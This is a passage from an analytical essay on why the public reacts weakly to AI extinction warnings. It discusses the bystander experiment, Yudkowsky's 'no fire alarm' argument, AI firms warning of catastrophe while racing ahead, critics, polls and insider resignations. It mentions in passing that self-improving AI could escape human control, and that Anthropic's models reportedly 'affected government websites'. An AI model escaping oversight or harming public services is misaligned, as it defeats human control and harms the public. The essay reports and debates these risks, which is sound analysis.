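One standard explanation is that each person may hope somebody else will take responsibility. The other is that each may hide their own worry, see that the others look calm, and conclude that nothing is wrong. The students' accounts support the second explanation. Those who stayed put told the researchers they had decided it wasn't a fire, and suggested steam or vapour from the air conditioning instead.

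### "No fire alarm"

Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) He points out that seeing smoke under a door is a better reason to believe in a fire than hearing an alarm, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears an alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. The alarm "tells us that it's socially okay to react to the fire", he writes in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *What’s a fire alarm for?* He argues that AGI has no such signal and that people should not wait for one.

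Events since then mostly support him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once expected to signal that AGI was imminent, such as winning at chess and Go, creating art and driving cars. AI has done all of these without general agreement that AGI was close. The page suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had agreed on it beforehand. AI systems reached that standard in 2025 without causing general alarm.

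The closest thing to an alarm came on 12 September 2026 when, within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). After that, nobody needed to feel eccentric for worrying about the speed of AI. Yet eleven weeks later there were still no new laws (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, but the episode suggests that making worry respectable does not by itself produce quick action.

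Yudkowsky thinks people in the smoky room experiment hesitate because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. If so, the experiment could explain why few people join a march against AI, but it would not explain well why they rank AI low in an online poll, where nobody is watching. Other people's calm could affect a private answer only by changing what people believe or how urgent the danger feels.

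There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to a whole society. The students had a few minutes to act and could easily walk out and tell someone. The public has had years to talk about AI and can read in the news that most other people are worried too. Bystanders in real emergencies are also often less passive. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, where at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time. Intervention was most likely when the most people were present. But a fight is easy to recognise, whereas people can disagree about what AI means, as they could about the smoke.

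The confederates in the experiment also kept quiet, whereas the heads of AI companies have warned of catastrophe and continued to build AI. The experiment did not test how people respond when someone raises an alarm and then carries on as before.

### Warning and building at the same time

Four of Anthropic's founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). In November 2026 they sold shares in the company to the public. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The warning in the prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because American law requires companies to disclose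 serious risks to investors.

Other companies have been similarly inconsistent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, comparing the current signs of danger to "fire alarms".

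The Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature three years earlier, organised a public attack on Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* objects that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its own pledges. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, one of the center's examples is that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary.

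Anthropic told Nolan that it wants to create a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that others have to compete on safety. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In his November essay, he adds that the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems.

On this argument, someone can sincerely fear AI and still build it. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if her company stays in the race and 12% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. She would keep building, even though a 10% chance of disaster appalls her. We can infer from her conduct that she doesn't expect quitting to help, but not that she thinks the danger is small.

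The weakness of this argument is that she has a fortune at stake in the two estimates. Every company can also make the same argument, and if the danger comes from their competition, they could all be raising the risk while each believes it is lowering it. Outsiders have good reason to distrust her judgement about whether to build, but that doesn't mean AI is safe. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), for example, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine but argues that nobody should entrust him with so much power.

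Governments have also sent mixed signals. On 21 January 2025, the day after revoking Biden's safety reporting rule, President Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. The same month, Britain published a plan to spread AI through its economy and public services, while its institute was studying how AI might escape control. In September 2026 David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic". Such reassurance from politicians might help explain why liberals became more worried about extinction and conservatives did not, though the polls don't test this.

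### Are the warnings self-serving?

Sacks also calls Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that tests and audits have fixed costs that a large laboratory can absorb but the many businesses that adapt small models could not. If an audit cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay for it, but the expense would ruin a company with $5 million in revenue.

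The risk is real, but legislators can reduce it by exempting small companies, as California did when it applied the heaviest duties in SB 53 only to large ones. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting small companies would therefore leave some risks uncovered, and a law that favours large companies can still make people safer.

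Sacks also argues that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. A single company doesn't, and Anthropic did delay training its next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and an agreement among rivals to slow down together could violate competition law. Asking for a law is therefore not proof of bad faith, though a longer delay would have been more convincing.

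Some critics think the warnings are advertising. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) calls "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department. MIT Technology Review described the company's messaging as a master class in "narrative capture", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The idea is plausible because warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful, which could appeal to investors.

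However, the warnings have also lost the companies goodwill. Anthropic told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that only wanted to impress customers could promote its models without mentioning human extinction.

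The advertising theory also can't explain why many people with no AI product to sell, such as university professors and pandemic specialists, signed the 2023 statement. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that month to speak freely about the risks. Academics may still want attention or research money, but they have no reason to help Anthropic sell shares. The signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* are weaker evidence, because someone can sign a complaint about Anthropic's conduct without expecting a catastrophe. They include mathematicians and philosophers, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI.

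### Whom people trust

In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. By contrast, in a Pew survey from autumn 2024, 76% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests.

None of these questions was about whom people believe on AI catastrophe. The figure for scientists also covers every field, and many leading AI scientists work for the companies that people distrust. Professors and chief executives both signed the 2023 statement, so a reader might have trusted it because of the professors or dismissed it because of the executives.

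Someone who thinks AI companies are irresponsible may doubt their warnings about extinction and still want the companies strictly regulated. That would fit the Quinnipiac poll, in which a large majority said they want independent safety standards.

Politicians have been more explicit about losing patience with the companies. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers say that AI leaders alternate between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Administration officials were angry that Amodei had attended a meeting with Trump in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had affected government websites, and one accused the company of "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

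This is direct evidence that the companies' behaviour has damaged their credibility in Washington, but not that it has prevented a law. Moreno might have opposed regulation anyway. Democratic representative Ro Khanna is also distrustful but drew the opposite conclusion, telling Curi that billionaires can't be trusted to make the decisions that keep people safe.

### Insiders who paid a price

A warning is more convincing when the speaker risks something by giving it. By that standard, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, is less convincing than the number of signers suggests. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and an employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the boss has signed. The signers also ask only for tools to slow AI down if necessary.

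The letter may have been more useful as a signal among the employees. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm also works by creating common knowledge. An engineer who had worried in private could now see that more than a thousand colleagues were willing to say so publicly.

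Resigning requires a greater sacrifice. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic went public. On the day its shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters, Nolan reports.

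Coxon's resignation attracted attention, but it is much less clear that it changed opinion. Just over two weeks later, a Quinnipiac poll found that about the same share of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good as in March. PauseAI's British branch gained its tens of thousands of sign-ups that month, so the resignation may have prompted some people who were already worried to act, although other AI news may have mattered as much.

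One resignation is also a small signal at a company the size of Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees. A person who hears that one of them quit in alarm may reasonably ask why the others stayed.

### How to tell this explanation apart

The companies' conduct poorly explains why a quarter of American voters call extinction likely but rank AI low. If it had convinced these voters that the danger was not serious, they would not have called extinction likely, though it might still make the danger feel less urgent to them. People who doubt that AI is dangerous are harder to interpret. Insiders know more about AI than most people, so a reasonable sceptic would also take account of what they do.

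We can tell the two apart by looking at whose behaviour people respond to. A sceptic should change their estimate of the risk more when an AI researcher quits than when the neighbours write to Congress, because the neighbours have no special knowledge of AI. Someone who mainly follows other people may respond as strongly to the neighbours as to the researcher. In Wood and colleagues' survey of household preparations, seeing acquaintances prepare had the strongest direct link to action, and few of those acquaintances can have been disaster experts.

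Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same warning about AI and adding a different true fact for each group except a control group, which would read only the warning. They would then ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is and offer them the chance to send a letter to Congress. The table shows how each explanation predicts the other groups' responses would differ from the control group's.

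| Added fact | Normalcy bias | Reasonable scepticism | No action to take | Signals from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies are still building stronger models | Estimates fall readily | Estimates fall a little, if at all | No change in letters | Fewer letters |
| A researcher gave up a job in protest | Estimates hardly rise | Estimates rise | No change in letters | More letters |
| Thousands of ordinary people have sent the letter | Little change | Little change in estimates | More letters, if people now think the letter will work | More letters, even if people don't think it will work |

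The last row needs care because a letter from one person is more useful if thousands of others write too, so researchers would have to ask people whether they think the letter will work, as well as count how many they send. They could also tell half of each group that their names will appear on a public list. If fear of looking foolish stops people, the list should deter those who have read only the warning much more than those who also know that thousands of others have already signed.
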